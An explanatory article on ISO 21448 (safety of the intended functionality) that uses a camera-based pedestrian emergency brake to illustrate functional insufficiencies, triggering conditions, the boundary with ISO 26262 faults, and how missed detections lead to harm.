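# Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions under ISO 21448 for learned components

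## What ISO 21448 covers: hazards without faults

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a car can drive at a pedestrian because its software did not detect a person in the camera image, even though the image was clear and the computer ran without error. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers SOTIF in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

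ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall either in what the engineers specified or in what the equipment can do. In the standard, a hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when people would judge it unacceptable in the given context by their society's moral standards. The goal is therefore a tolerable level of risk, which someone has to state and defend, rather than zero risk.

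### Functional safety and the gap it leaves

ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262, an older series of standards on functional safety. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Malfunctions can come from random hardware failures or systematic faults. Random hardware failures occur unpredictably in individual units, such as when a memory cell flips or a solder joint cracks. Systematic faults, such as software bugs, arise during design or production and are present in every copy of the product.

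Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which identifies vehicle-level hazards and sets a safety goal for each, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". The other parts of the series contain requirements and recommendations for avoiding or controlling failures that could violate those goals. If a camera cable comes loose, for instance, a monitoring circuit can detect the missing signal, switch the function off and warn the driver.

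For example, a car might have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. One camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, and a neural network, the detector, marks the pedestrians in each image. A braking controller uses those marks to work out whether a collision is close and brakes if the driver does not react. The manufacturer's stated operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to work, covers urban roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and dry weather or rain. One wet evening, a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb under a street lamp. The detector marks nobody, so the controller does not brake.

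The car had no faults to repair after the accident. The lens, chip and cable met their specifications, the code did what the programmers wrote, and the monitoring circuit registered a healthy signal throughout. ISO 26262 does not address this accident because, as ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448, the older series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make a system deviate from it. This car did not deviate from its intended functionality, which, as built, was inadequate for the conditions on that street that evening.

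A detector that overlooks dark coats in the rain could be said to have a systematic fault, since the weakness arose during development and is present in every car of the series, like a software bug. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read this way, but treats them separately because the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262. This is sensible, since code reviews and monitoring circuits will not reveal a missed pedestrian in the rain, whereas driving or simulating many wet evenings might. But the distinction is based on the remedy rather than the nature of the defect, and it is not sharp. ISO's own overview of causes and standards assigns several causes to both documents, including weather, other road users and foreseeable misuse.

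### Scope and exclusions

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need proper situational awareness to be safe and that get it from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It gives particular attention to emergency intervention systems and driving automation of Levels 1 to 5. At Level 0 the driver does everything, while at Level 5 the system drives under all conditions and needs no human to fall back on. The standard covers series-production road vehicles except mopeds. Camera-based emergency braking is a central case, since the standard's 2019 forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, named emergency braking systems as an example in its scope.

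The scope extends beyond the sensor and its software. It includes maps and radio messages from other vehicles or the roadside where they can affect SOTIF, as well as remote operators whose instructions can lead to a hazard. ISO also mentions non-electronic factors, such as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and vibration where a sensor is mounted. Two functions that are harmless separately can also produce a hazard together, as when the parking brake engages while the car is driving itself.

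The 2022 edition does not apply to:

- faults that ISO 26262 covers;
- cybersecurity threats, for which there is a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434;
- hazards that come directly from the technology of a system, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar (a laser scanner);
- electric shock, fire, smoke, toxicity and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality directly causes them;
- feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

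The last item needs a boundary, because the standard covers ordinary misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself. The draft that went to a vote, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives an example of abuse in which a driver attaches a substitute hand to the wheel to fool the "hands on wheel" sensor.

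ISO also does not intend the standard for older functions with well-established testing methods, such as airbags and stability control. This exemption depends on those methods, so a redesigned function could lose it. In the 2021 draft, ISO remarked that SOTIF work could become relevant to airbags if complex sensing of the road and cabin replaced the accelerometer that triggers them today.

For systems inside the scope, ISO lists three example causes of hazardous behaviour without faults. Each has a counterpart in the car with the pedestrian brake:

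1. The function may be unable to perceive the environment correctly. The woman in the dark coat is such a case.
2. The function, system or algorithm may lack robustness against variations in sensor input, against diverse environmental conditions, or in the rules of thumb that combine several sensors. The detector might mark a man in one image and lose him in the next, when a headlamp reflects off the wet road.
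3. A decision-making algorithm may behave unexpectedly, or people may expect something different from it. The controller might hold back until several images in a row show a pedestrian, while the driver counts on it to brake at once.

ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to functions, systems and algorithms that use machine learning. The 2019 edition mentioned machine learning in passing, under the first cause. The 2022 edition ties it to all three causes and, in its overview of causes and standards, lists functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately, which the 2021 draft did not.

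### How a neural detector comes to miss someone

Developers train a pedestrian detector on a large number of road images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call this supervised learning in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, railway, car and other industries. The training set consists of pairs (x, u), where x is an input, here an image, and u is the correct answer, here the boxes. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function h_θ, often many millions of numbers in a modern detector, to bring the function's answers on the training images as close as possible to the boxes people drew. The white paper covers learning in which training ends before the product goes into service and the parameters stay fixed from then on.

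According to Delseny and colleagues, how far the finished detector falls short of an ideal one depends on three distances. Let f be the ideal function, which is not available in practice.

- The approximation error is the distance from f to the closest function that the chosen type of network can represent at all.
- The estimation (or generalisation) error is the distance from that closest function to the best one obtainable from the training set, which is only a sample of all possible images.
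- The optimisation error is the distance from the best obtainable function to the one at which the training procedure actually stops.

If the training images contain few dark coats on wet evenings, the estimation error is likely to be large in those conditions. Delseny and colleagues note that this meaning of "error" is unrelated to its meaning in dependability engineering, where an error is a step towards a system failure. Estimation errors are inherent in learning, so they remain even when every step of development has gone to plan. The white paper also notes that a learned component's behaviour depends essentially on data, whereas conventional software's depends essentially on its instructions. Reading every line of the detector's code therefore reveals very little about how well it detects people in dark coats.

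The detector produces a set of candidate boxes for each image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold and discard every box below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the box around the woman in the dark coat scores 0.42, the controller never receives it. Failing to report an object that is present is called a false negative. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would have reported her, along with more shadows and litter bins that look like people. These false positives can make the car brake hard unnecessarily with another car close behind. Changing the threshold reduces one hazard but increases the other. The 2019 specification and the 2021 draft each have an annex section with a worked example of how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false alarms in emergency braking.

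Counting false negatives requires a record of who was really there, called the ground truth. In ISO's strict use of the term, only a simulation can contain a complete and objective scene, while a vehicle or human driver on a real road perceives an incomplete, inaccurate and potentially erroneous projection of the scene. Tests on recorded images instead use boxes drawn by people, which are good but not perfect. If the person labelling the images also overlooked a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet evening, the test will score the detector's miss as correct.

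### Four scenario areas and the order of work

In ISO's usage, a scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes and the actions and events that connect them. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known to the developers and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. In the clause headings of the 2021 draft, known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios are Area 3. The other two areas contain the known and unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

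The developers of an emergency brake probably list a child running out from behind a parked van as a scenario from the first day. If the brake fails in that scenario, the scenario belongs to Area 2, and the team can reproduce it, change the system and test again. A person in a dark coat under a street lamp in the rain belongs to Area 3 until somebody thinks of that scenario or encounters it. Analysis and testing move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, and improvements to the system then make them harmless. In its 2019 specification, ISO assigned verification mainly to Area 2 and validation mainly to Area 3.

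The sorting is always specific to one system. A crossing that is hazardous for one detector may be harmless for another. Retraining changes the parameters all at once, so a new version of a detector can fail in a scenario that the old one handled.

Clauses 5 to 13 of the 2022 edition follow the course of a development project. Applied to the emergency brake, they come to this:

| Clause | Subject | In the example |
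|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | Engineers write down what the brake should do, in which ODD, and how camera, detector and controller share the task. |
| 6 | Hazards and their risk | The team finds two hazards, not braking for a person and braking for nothing, and sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable. |
| 7 | Potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The team looks for weaknesses of the detector and for the conditions, such as rain at night, that would bring them out. |
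| 8 | Functional modifications | The manufacturer fits a better camera, retrains the detector or restricts the function. |
| 9 | Verification and validation strategy | The team plans which tests to run and where. |
| 10 | Known scenarios | Testers check sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the integrated system. |
| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Testers estimate the risk from scenarios that nobody has listed. |
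| 12 | Achievement of the SOTIF | Reviewers weigh the evidence and recommend for or against release. |
| 13 | Operation | The manufacturer watches cars in the field and resolves the problems that appear. |

Clause 8 ends by updating the input to Clause 5, so after each modification the team returns to the specification and repeats the analysis.

### Editions and revisions

ISO published its first document on the subject, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019. A PAS, or publicly available specification, lets ISO publish guidance before a full International Standard is ready. ISO wrote this one for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2 and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. Only the objectives at the head of its clauses were binding, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had met them. ISO has since withdrawn the document.

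ISO 21448:2022 replaced ISO/PAS 21448:2019 in June 2022. The new edition extends the scope to every level of driving automation, revises the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and adds Clause 13 on the operation phase. It also replaces the 2019 term "triggering event" with "triggering condition", and "performance limitation", used in 2019 and in the 2021 draft, with "performance insufficiency". Papers from those years often use the older terms.

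A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute, work began on 14 October 2025 in the ISO working group that also handles functional safety. The project reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and the wording of its published scope is so far identical to that of the 2022 edition. The 2022 edition remains in force until the new one appears, although ISO lists it as "to be revised". ISO 26262 is also changing. The comment period on a working draft of its vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026.

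ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), was published in December 2024. It adds causes of error specific to AI and focuses on machine learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the framework to a vehicle's object-detection function, which is much like the detector in the emergency brake.

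ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The 2024 document addresses risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, while the new series addresses risk from "AI errors". Two technical reports have been in preparation since 2 June 2026, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

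## Specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. Engineers correct a specification insufficiency by changing a requirement, and usually correct a performance insufficiency with better equipment. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard. German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

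### The definitions in the 2022 edition

ISO (2022) defines a specification insufficiency ("insufficiency of specification") as a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to an unwanted effect when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to such an effect in the same way. The unwanted effects are hazardous vehicle behaviour and an inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, certain kinds of misuse. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario, such as a dark coat on a wet evening, that initiates the system's reaction.

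ISO's examples of technical limitations are limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation, such as brakes that build up force too slowly. "Specification" here includes requirements that engineers derive from the original specification, from safety analyses or from assumptions about other parts of the car, even if the company stores them in a database under another name. If the detector team wrongly assumes that the braking controller needs to know about pedestrians only within 30 m, the resulting requirement can be a specification insufficiency.

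ISO 21448 calls a limitation a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to one of the two effects. The distinction matters because every component has limits, such as a camera's finite range, and most of them never hurt anyone. If an engineer working on the emergency brake finds that the detector often misses people carrying umbrellas, the team has a potential performance insufficiency. The car may still stop in time, because the detector finds the same person in every second image and the controller may compensate for the missed ones. If a simulated crossing shows the car driving on, the team can drop the word "potential".

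Whether an insufficiency is potential does not depend on whether it is known. ISO 21448 notes that both specification and performance insufficiencies can be unknown at a given point in the system's life. The detector that missed the woman in the dark coat already had a functional insufficiency when the manufacturer released the car, although nobody knew it.

The definitions cover an effect involving indirect misuse as well as hazardous behaviour, so they include weaknesses in equipment that never controls the car's motion, such as a camera that watches the driver. In ISO's terms, indirect misuse does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control or an accident more severe, as when a driver falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers. ISO describes a highway assistant with a driver camera. A weakness in the car's sensing can put it on a wrong trajectory, and a weakness in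 the camera can make it fail to detect inattention. Harm occurs when the triggering conditions for both weaknesses are present and the driver is inattentive.

Both definitions rely on the term "hazardous behaviour", which Putze and colleagues found to be undefined in both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The diagrams in ISO 21448 show it as behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause and that can lead to a hazard. Using this as the definition would be circular, since the definitions of hazard and functional insufficiency already depend on hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues propose starting with harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. Triggering condition and functional insufficiency can then be defined from these terms without circularity. This lets a team decide whether hard braking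 for a shadow is hazardous before it knows the cause. They also stress that behaviour includes omissions, such as failing to adjust the car's speed or distance.

### Changes in wording since 2019

In the introduction to the 2019 specification, ISO gave performance limitations as its example of what causes hazards without failures. Its definition of SOTIF named foreseeable misuse as a separate cause, alongside functional insufficiencies. In the 2021 draft, ISO put specification insufficiencies next to performance limitations in the introduction and treated misuse that directly causes hazardous behaviour as a possible triggering condition. The 2022 edition changed the wording again:

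| | 2021 draft | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Term for a technical shortfall | performance limitation | performance insufficiency |
| Link between a specification and its effect | "leading to" | "contributing to" |
| Role of the triggering condition | "in combination with" | "when activated by" |
| Effects that count | hazardous behaviour | hazardous behaviour, or inability to deal with indirect misuse |

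The change from "performance limitation" to "performance insufficiency" probably altered little in substance. In the draft, ISO already noted that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour by definition, and used "potential" for unproven cases. But "performance limitation" could suggest an ordinary data-sheet limit, which every sensor has. The 2022 edition keeps "limitation" for the technical fact and uses "insufficiency" for a limitation that contributes to a hazard. ISO's foreword does not explain the new name, so this interpretation is an inference.

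The change from "leading to" to "contributing to" matters more. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and fails to brake only if both miss a pedestrian. The camera's weakness does not lead to hazardous behaviour by itself, but it contributes to it. The 2022 wording clearly covers this case, whereas the draft wording was open to dispute. Adding indirect misuse also widens the definition, as the driver camera shows.

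### Vehicle level and element level

ISO's scope separates the whole vehicle from its elements, which are parts of the electronic system such as a camera or an object detector. At vehicle level, the scope names only specification insufficiencies of the intended functionality. At element level, it names both specification and performance insufficiencies. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a paper on analysing errors in automated driving, give examples that fit these categories, as does ISO:

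| Level | Specification insufficiency | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | The specified braking is too weak for the scenario. | The scope names none. |
| Element | The specified detection range is too short for the ODD. | The detector finds too few obstacles. |

Emergency braking can illustrate a specification insufficiency, using invented numbers. At 60 km/h, a car travels 16.7 m every second. If the specification limits braking to 4 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the car needs about 35 m to stop once the brakes are on. A person who steps out 25 m ahead is then in danger even if the camera, detector and brakes all work exactly as planned, because the specified braking limit is too low.

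Now suppose the car may brake at full force, and half a second passes between detection and braking. On a dry road, decelerating at 8 m/s², it stops within about 26 m of the point of detection. The engineers therefore require the detector to find pedestrians at up to 30 m, and it does. But the ODD includes rain. On a wet road, decelerating at 5 m/s², the car needs about 36 m, so it would still be travelling at about 28 km/h when it reached a pedestrian detected at 30 m. The 30 m requirement was a mistake in the specification of an element, the detector.

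Suppose the engineers correct the range and also require the detector to find 99 out of 100 pedestrians on wet evenings, but it finds 93. This is a performance insufficiency, because the requirement was sound but the detector cannot meet it.

ISO's example of an uncommon road sign can be a specification gap at either vehicle or element level. The gap is at vehicle level if nobody specified what the car should do at such a sign, and at element level if the engineers specified the response but left the sign off the list the sign recogniser has to know. In both cases, the recogniser may perform excellently on every sign on its list.

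The 2022 edition is less clear about whether a performance insufficiency can exist at vehicle level. The note to its definition of performance insufficiency mentions only elements, which agrees with the scope, but the note to its definition of functional insufficiency refers to both specification and performance insufficiencies "at the vehicle level". The corresponding note in the 2021 draft matched the scope, so the broader wording is new. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept both kinds at both levels, although their example of a performance insufficiency is an object detector. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a paper on a trajectory planner, also places functional insufficiencies at both levels and does not restrict either kind to one level.

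The difference affects records more than safety. For example, a car's camera, detector, controller and brakes might each meet their own time limits but together take 0.7 seconds to respond, when the car must respond within 0.5. A team that follows the standard's scope would record a specification insufficiency, because the individual limits allowed too long a total response time. Another team might record a performance insufficiency of the vehicle. Both would have to redistribute the time and speed something up. Problems are more likely when two companies compare their records and find the same late stop classified differently.

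### Sorting an insufficiency and choosing a remedy

These examples imply that engineers can assess one element at a time by asking whether it met its specification and whether that specification was adequate. A specification is adequate if the car would satisfy the acceptance criterion when all its elements met their specifications.

| Finding | Class | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|
| The element met an adequate specification. | No functional insufficiency in this element | Other elements, or the specification of the whole vehicle |
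| The element met an inadequate specification. | Specification insufficiency | A corrected requirement, then a check that the element can meet it |
| The element missed an adequate specification. | Performance insufficiency, unless a fault is to blame | A better sensor, retraining or more computing power; otherwise a narrower ODD |

An element can also miss a specification that was itself inadequate, in which case both need fixing. Correcting a requirement can also expose a performance insufficiency. When the team raises the required detection range from 30 m to 40 m, it may find that a person at 40 m covers too few pixels for the detector to recognise. A limited detection range can fall under either heading, depending on the requirement. If the car needs 40 m and its radar reaches only 30 m, this is a performance insufficiency if the requirement was 40 m and a specification insufficiency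 if it was 30 m. The trajectory-planner paper treats the limited range of a front radar as a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima's badly chosen detection range is a specification insufficiency.

The two kinds of insufficiency can also occur together. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load, which is a performance insufficiency. The engineers also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for a falling load, which is a specification insufficiency. Better sensors would help with the first problem, but a change to the specification might also compensate for it, such as a rule to keep a greater distance behind every truck.

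The test needs requirements that allow for occasional misses. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, considers a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a lengthwise error of at most 1 m. It states that no state-of-the-art perception system can do this with probability 1, and that intensive testing will always find violations. Without a permitted rate of violations, every detector fails the requirement and the test cannot separate good detectors from bad ones.

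The rate that an element needs depends in turn on the rest of the car. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. From this evidence they estimate failure probabilities of p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The sensor with no misses gets a probability above zero because 1,000 successes do not rule out a rare failure. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the pedestrian is

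p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 90,000. A miss rate of 3 in 1,000 could be far too high for a car with a single sensor and adequate for one sensor of three. The calculation depends on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis, and rain that impairs two sensors at once would undermine it. They also criticise ISO 21448 for suggesting that developers of Level 3 systems and above break a risk limit for the vehicle down into verifiable performance for each component while staying vague about how to do it. Without that step, nobody can say whether an element's specification is adequate.

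Specification insufficiencies are harder to find because they can come from missing knowledge of how a car should behave in its environment, and testing against the specification cannot reveal what its writers did not know. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on representing risk in automated driving, ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. With learned components, it can be impossible to tell the two kinds of insufficiency apart, since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

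### The boundary with systematic faults

An element that misses its specification seems much like an element with a fault. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A detector that finds 93 pedestrians when its designers intended it to find 99 could fit that definition.

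In the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, ISO acknowledged that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. The 2022 edition keeps this statement word for word and gives almost the same reason for a separate standard. However, it drops the word "distinct" from the draft's nearby description of functional safety and SOTIF as "distinct and complementary" aspects of safety.

A note in the 2022 edition gives some further support for the separation. ISO describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, taking into account limits inherent in the components and technology. On this reading, a detector with an unavoidable miss rate is behaving as intended when it misses someone, so it is not malfunctioning. Werling and colleagues disagree, remarking that the system's intended behaviour is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian. They prefer to treat a sensor's insufficiency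 as part of functional safety, as they say engineers do outside the car industry.

The emergency brake's detector gave the woman in the dark coat a score of 0.42, and the car could miss her for three different reasons. If the design sets the confidence threshold at 0.4, which would have kept her box, but a programmer types 0.9 by mistake, the software deviates from its design. This is a systematic fault, which a code review can find. If the design sets the threshold at 0.9 and the programmer enters 0.9, the software correctly implements a bad requirement, which is a specification insufficiency. If the threshold is a sensible 0.5 and the detector scores her at 0.42 because it performs poorly on dark coats, the car has a performance insufficiency.

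*The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on a system architecture for automated driving, cites a study of disengagements in human-supervised automated test cars, which attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. Those shares depend on how the investigators classified each case, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a method aimed only at faults would miss most of the problems. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also separates functional insufficiencies from systematic failures, on the grounds that research under ISO 26262 has already studied systematic failures well.

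Werling and colleagues agree that ISO 26262 alone is unsuitable for perception. It relies on engineers resolving every error they identify, which is impossible for a component that will always have infrequent but non-negligible failures. But they object to using two separate frameworks, because keeping the activities and documents of both in step takes extra effort. They think dividing the work between the two standards works up to Level 2, where the driver can step in. In their lane-keeping example, no driver could control a sudden extreme steering movement, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism under ISO 26262. The driver can probably correct a mild drift out of the lane, so a target such as one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and engineers can demonstrate it by road testing under ISO 21448.

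From Level 3 upwards, the driver is no longer a ready fallback, so the components that detect and respond to danger must meet strict requirements for both faults and performance. Werling and colleagues accept that the measures for the two differ, but argue that large parts of the development work are identical or could be unified. They are defending their own framework, which avoids the terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality". Their argument about duplicate work is strong, but developers still need to distinguish a typing error from a weak detector because the two need different repairs.

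### The definition of safety behind both terms

Koopman and Widen examine the concept of safety underlying the two insufficiencies. ISO 21448 adopts the ISO 26262 definitions of safety and risk. Both definitions depend on harm, which means physical injury or damage to people's health and excludes property damage.

Robotaxis in San Francisco have stopped in traffic when they could not handle a situation safely, and some blocked emergency vehicles. Emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later counted 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured anyone. If engineers specified that the car should stop when in doubt, it met its specification. Whether that specification was insufficient depends on whether stopping counts as hazardous behaviour. One could argue that it does, since delaying an ambulance can lead to a death.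 Koopman and Widen do not want to rely on such broad readings, because companies that mainly seek compliance have an incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation.

Koopman and Widen also criticise the assumption that developers can make a specification complete enough before release. ISO 21448 allows for iterative improvement, but it still presumes that the risk is reasonable when the car first goes on sale. They doubt that this is always possible if hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that there are very many of them and each is very rare. For example, suppose there are 10,000 different hazards, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million km on average. It then meets one of them every 10,000 km on average. A test fleet that drives a million km would encounter about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would remove only about 1% of the hazards.

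The definitions allow for this problem, since a specification insufficiency can be unknown at any point in the system's life. Clause 13 also requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system after release, and a system can be free of unreasonable risk while some gaps remain. The criticism therefore applies more to the release decision than to the vocabulary, and it is strongest for cars without a driver who can make up for what the specification omits.

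A human driver can decide not to set out in a storm, but a driverless car has to detect when conditions have moved outside its ODD and then respond safely. Koopman and Widen point out that a system based on machine learning may not detect the change if the relevant feature was absent from its training. A specification that covers only behaviour inside the ODD would therefore be inadequate, even if everything in it were correct.

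Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, typically including the absence of unreasonable risk. Other constraints could limit the harm to particular groups or prohibit breaking traffic law. They mention a recall of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and reduced injuries overall, they argue, people would probably still regard the risk as unreasonable. Under their proposal, the rolling-stop specification would fail because it broke a constraint, even if no one showed that it increased the total risk of injury. They present the new definitions as the start of a discussion.

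## How a triggering condition leads to a hazard

A functional insufficiency does no harm until the car meets conditions that bring it out. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with indirect misuse. In the emergency-brake example, the dark coat is a condition of the scene that can bring out the detector's weakness with dark clothing. As with insufficiencies, the condition is only "potential" until someone has shown that it can initiate the reaction.

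In the 2019 specification, ISO used the term "triggering event" for conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event". The word "event" fitted poorly because ISO defined an event in the same document as an occurrence at a certain place and point in time, whereas conditions such as dark clothing or a wet road can last all evening. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, refers to the 2022 edition but still reproduces the 2019 definition.

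ISO wrote in the introductions to the 2019 specification and the 2021 draft that a trigger was necessary "in many instances", which allowed for hazardous behaviour without one. The 2022 introduction omits this phrase, and by definition every functional insufficiency now needs a trigger to activate it. A trigger therefore need not be unusual. If the specification limits braking to 4 m/s², a person stepping out 25 m ahead is enough to activate the insufficiency.

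### From the scene to the injury

ISO describes a chain of causes that runs from the triggering condition to the harm. For the woman in the dark coat, it looks like this:

| Link | In the example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | She wears a dark coat on a wet evening. | A light-coloured coat |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector recognises dark clothing poorly in the rain. | Training on more images of this kind |
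| Output insufficiency | The detector sends the controller no box for her. | A lower confidence threshold |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake. | A radar that also reports pedestrians |
| Hazardous event | The unbraked car approaches her while she is in its lane. | An empty road |
| Harm | The car hits and injures her. | A driver who brakes in time |

A triggering condition that activates a functional insufficiency of an element causes an output insufficiency. The output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour, alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements. When the functional insufficiency is at vehicle level, as with the 4 m/s² limit, the triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour without an intermediate output insufficiency.

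The hazard is the potential for a collision that the missing braking creates. ISO treats the conditions that turn the hazard into harm, and anyone's failure to gain control in time, as contributing factors rather than sources of harm. So the woman's step off the kerb contributes to her injury, but the source is the car's behaviour.

### Combined insufficiencies and misuse

ISO 21448 calls an element's insufficiency "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, and "multiple-point" if it does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. The label depends on the car's architecture. In a car with only a camera, the detector's weakness at detecting people in dark coats is a single-point insufficiency. If the manufacturer adds a radar that can apply the brakes independently, the same weakness becomes multiple-point.

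The radar might then lose the woman's weak echo beside a parked van, so the car misses her only when she is both wearing a dark coat and next to a van. A shared trigger, such as heavy rain that impairs both sensors, is more dangerous than two unrelated ones because the second sensor fails when the first does.

Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, so it is a potential triggering condition. In an example from ISO, a driver activates a motorway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. Activating a system outside its ODD counts as direct misuse whether or not the car has a positioning component that would prevent it. The 2021 draft also mentions a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. Misuse can also be only part of a triggering condition, in which case other conditions must be present before the car behaves hazardously.

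Indirect misuse has its effect later in the sequence. A driver who reads messages because he trusts the automatic emergency brake removes the last chance to brake for the woman, though he does not stop the detector from finding her. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car drives itself affects only the severity of an accident.

### Why one missed frame is usually harmless

The chain from triggering condition to hazard does not include time, but a detector processes many images a second and can miss a person in one and find her in the next. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brakes at 8 m/s². It needs v²/2a ≈ 12 m to stop. If a pedestrian in its lane is detectable from 40 m, the car can travel about 28 m, which takes 2 s, before it must brake. At 10 frames a second, and ignoring all delays, the detector has about 20 frames in which to find the pedestrian.

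If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first 20 frames and reports her in the 21st, the car is 12.2 m away and just stops. After 21 misses, it brakes from 10.8 m and hits her at about 16 km/h. After 25 misses, the impact speed is about 37 km/h. In general, the number of initial misses the car can absorb is

n = ⌊(R − v²/2a − vτ) / (vΔt)⌋,

where R is the distance at which the pedestrian becomes detectable, τ the delay between detection and braking, Δt the time between frames, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Without delay, the formula gives:

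| Speed | Braking | Detectable from | Misses the car can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 42 |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 20 |
| 60 km/h | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 13 |
| 50 km/h | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 40 m | 14 |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 9 |
| 60 km/h | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 40 m | 7 |
| 60 km/h | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 30 m | 1 |

A half-second delay leaves five fewer frames in every row. With that delay, the car in the last row cannot stop in time even if the detector never misses. The same miss can therefore be harmless at 30 km/h on a dry road and fatal at 60 km/h in the rain.

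The controller's logic also determines which patterns of misses cause a collision. If the controller brakes fully at the first detection and keeps braking, only an unbroken run of 21 misses causes one. If it requires three consecutive detections so that it doesn't brake for shadows, the car can still avoid a collision after 18 initial misses, because detections in frames 19 to 21 trigger braking in time. But if the detector misses every third frame, only seven of the 21, it never reports the pedestrian three times in a row and the car never brakes.

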